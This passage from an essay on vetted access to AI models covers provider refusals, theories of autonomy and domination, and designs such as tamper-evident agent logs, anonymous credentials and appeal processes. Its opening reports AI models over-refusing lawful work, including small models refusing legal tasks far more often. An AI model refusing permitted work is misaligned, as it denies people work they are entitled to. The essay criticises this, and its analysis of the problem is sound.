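A provider could do this without intending to. It gets bad publicity when its model helps a criminal, but few people hear about a tester who got a refusal, so it is likely to err on the side of caution. It also loses business if it refuses too much, which limits the problem. Some refusals may not reflect anyone's judgement. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) reports that small models, of the kind lawyers might run privately, refused two to 20 times as often when told they were assisting with legal work. These models are far weaker than Claude or ChatGPT, but the result shows that refusals can have little to do with danger.

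A fairer baseline would be what the provider would let everyone do if it could not vet anyone. The provider might allow very little with a model that can hack into a power station, so vetting would give users more freedom. But if last year's model analyzed malware for anyone, vetting users for that work mostly restores what they used to have. Outsiders cannot observe this baseline, but they could make a reasonable guess from what rival models allow, and a better one if providers published how often their general models refuse lawful requests.

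### Options and arbitrary power

Counting answers is also a crude way to measure freedom. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an autonomous person needs an adequate range of options, the mental ability to plan her life, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He imagined a man stuck in a pit with enough food to survive, who can decide when to eat and when to scratch his ear but has no choices that matter. He also imagined a woman on a small island, hunted by a fierce animal, who makes important choices all day, but only about staying alive.

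On Raz's view, losing an option does not necessarily make someone less autonomous. A security firm that cannot get exploits from Claude may be able to use another model or write them itself, in which case the refusal is just an inconvenience. Refusals are more serious for a small firm if every leading provider turns it away and its clients expect the speed that AI makes possible. It also matters which answers a user gets, since the tester's 80 answers would do little to make up for the 20 she did not get if her job depended on those 20.

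Raz's idea supports the case for vetting, because vetted access can turn an inadequate range of options into an adequate one. But the security of those options also matters, and Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) is more useful on that point. For Pettit, a person is unfree if somebody else has the power to interfere arbitrarily in her choices, even if he never does. His example is a slave with a kind master. The master may leave her alone for years, but she still has to watch his moods and keep his favor. Power stops being arbitrary when something forces its holder to take her interests into account, such as a rule he must follow or a way for her to contest what he does.

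Clauses that let a provider suspend access at its "sole discretion" create a much milder form of this problem. Even if OpenAI never suspends an honest customer, a testing firm that earns most of its income through vetted access has reason to avoid a prompt that might look bad, tone down a blog post criticising OpenAI's safeguards, and accept new terms without complaint. Even perfect statistics on wrongful suspensions would not measure this effect, because no wrongful suspensions would have occurred.

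Nearly every business has some power over its customers, but whether it dominates them depends on how hard it is for them to leave. A café owner who may refuse to serve people does not dominate them, because they can easily go elsewhere. A firm has little to fear from its AI provider if it can switch to a rival model in an afternoon, but more if it has spent months getting approval and has built its software around one model. An employee whose manager can read her conversations for any reason may be worse off than a firm in either position, because she would have to change jobs to escape the monitoring.

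Providers need some discretion. If an account appears to be attacking a hospital, the provider should be able to suspend it without two weeks' notice. But that urgency justifies only the suspension, and the provider could still let an honest customer appeal the next day.

### Designs that would cost users less

Evidence makes an appeal easier to win, but the provider now often has most of it. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that people should have a complete record of everything AI agents do on their own computers, and presents a prototype. The prototype turns each logged action into a short code called a hash, which changes if anyone alters the entry. It then combines the hashes in pairs, and the results in pairs, until a single hash represents the whole log. Someone who wrote down that hash on Monday can check on Friday whether anyone has changed Monday's entries. To prove that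 one action is in a log of 10,000, a user has to supply only about 14 hashes of 32 bytes each and can keep the other entries private.

The main weakness is that a user with full access to her computer can stop the program and build a new log with a false history. A provider would have little reason to trust her log unless she had already given the code to an outsider, and the prototype has no system for this yet. The prototype also records only agents on the user's own machine. Customer-held storage for hosted models already exists, but it gives the records to companies rather than to the individuals who wrote the prompts.

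Under other designs, a provider would learn less about the people who apply. If a certification body put a digitally signed certificate on a tester's phone, she could use the phone to prove to Anthropic that the certificate is valid without revealing her name or the certificate's number. This technique, called a zero-knowledge proof, is decades old, and Google has used it to let people prove their age. EU law also requires member states to offer digital identity wallets, which must let people show some details and withhold others. However, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to accept anonymous proofs for vetted access.

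Providers may be wary of anonymous credentials because they want to keep out people they have banned. The tester's phone could solve this by giving Anthropic the same code each time she returns and giving OpenAI a different one. Anthropic could then ban the code without knowing whose it was. It still would not know whether she had permission to test a particular system, and it could not give the police a name after a serious attack. Her prompts might also reveal who she is. Anonymous credentials therefore look promising for malware analysis and similar defensive work, but a provider would be reckless to accept them from someone who wanted to attack power grids.

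Song and colleagues propose letting the author of a chat in a shared account make it private, visible to a group or public. An employer could adapt this to find a middle ground between full monitoring and none, by letting software scan every conversation but allowing a person to open one only after a flag, and by telling the employee when this happens. Parts of this already exist; Nightfall's product for Claude, for example, can notify the user as well as the administrator.

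Companies can give users reasons for decisions about their access, and hear appeals, without new technology. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should be able to trace what an AI agent did, limit it and contest it afterwards, and finds that few documented systems reliably allow all three. Decisions about a user's access should meet a similar standard. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires most online platforms to give reasons when they suspend an account and to allow an appeal, including to an outside dispute body. It is unclear whether the act covers vetted access to an AI model, but it shows that large companies can provide reasons and appeals for millions of users.

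A detailed reason for a suspension could teach an attacker how to avoid the next flag. A provider could instead give the user a general reason and show the full evidence to an independent reviewer. The reviewer would cost money, but probably not much if suspensions of honest users are as rare as providers hope.

Providers usually delete stored prompts after 30 days unless they have flagged them, but expiry dates are less common for suspensions and for the monitoring rules themselves. A provider could promise to end a suspension after ten days unless a reviewer renewed it and gave reasons, so that a slow review would not prolong it. It could also promise to let a storage rule lapse each year unless it published the number of misuse cases found only through stored prompts. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have made either promise.
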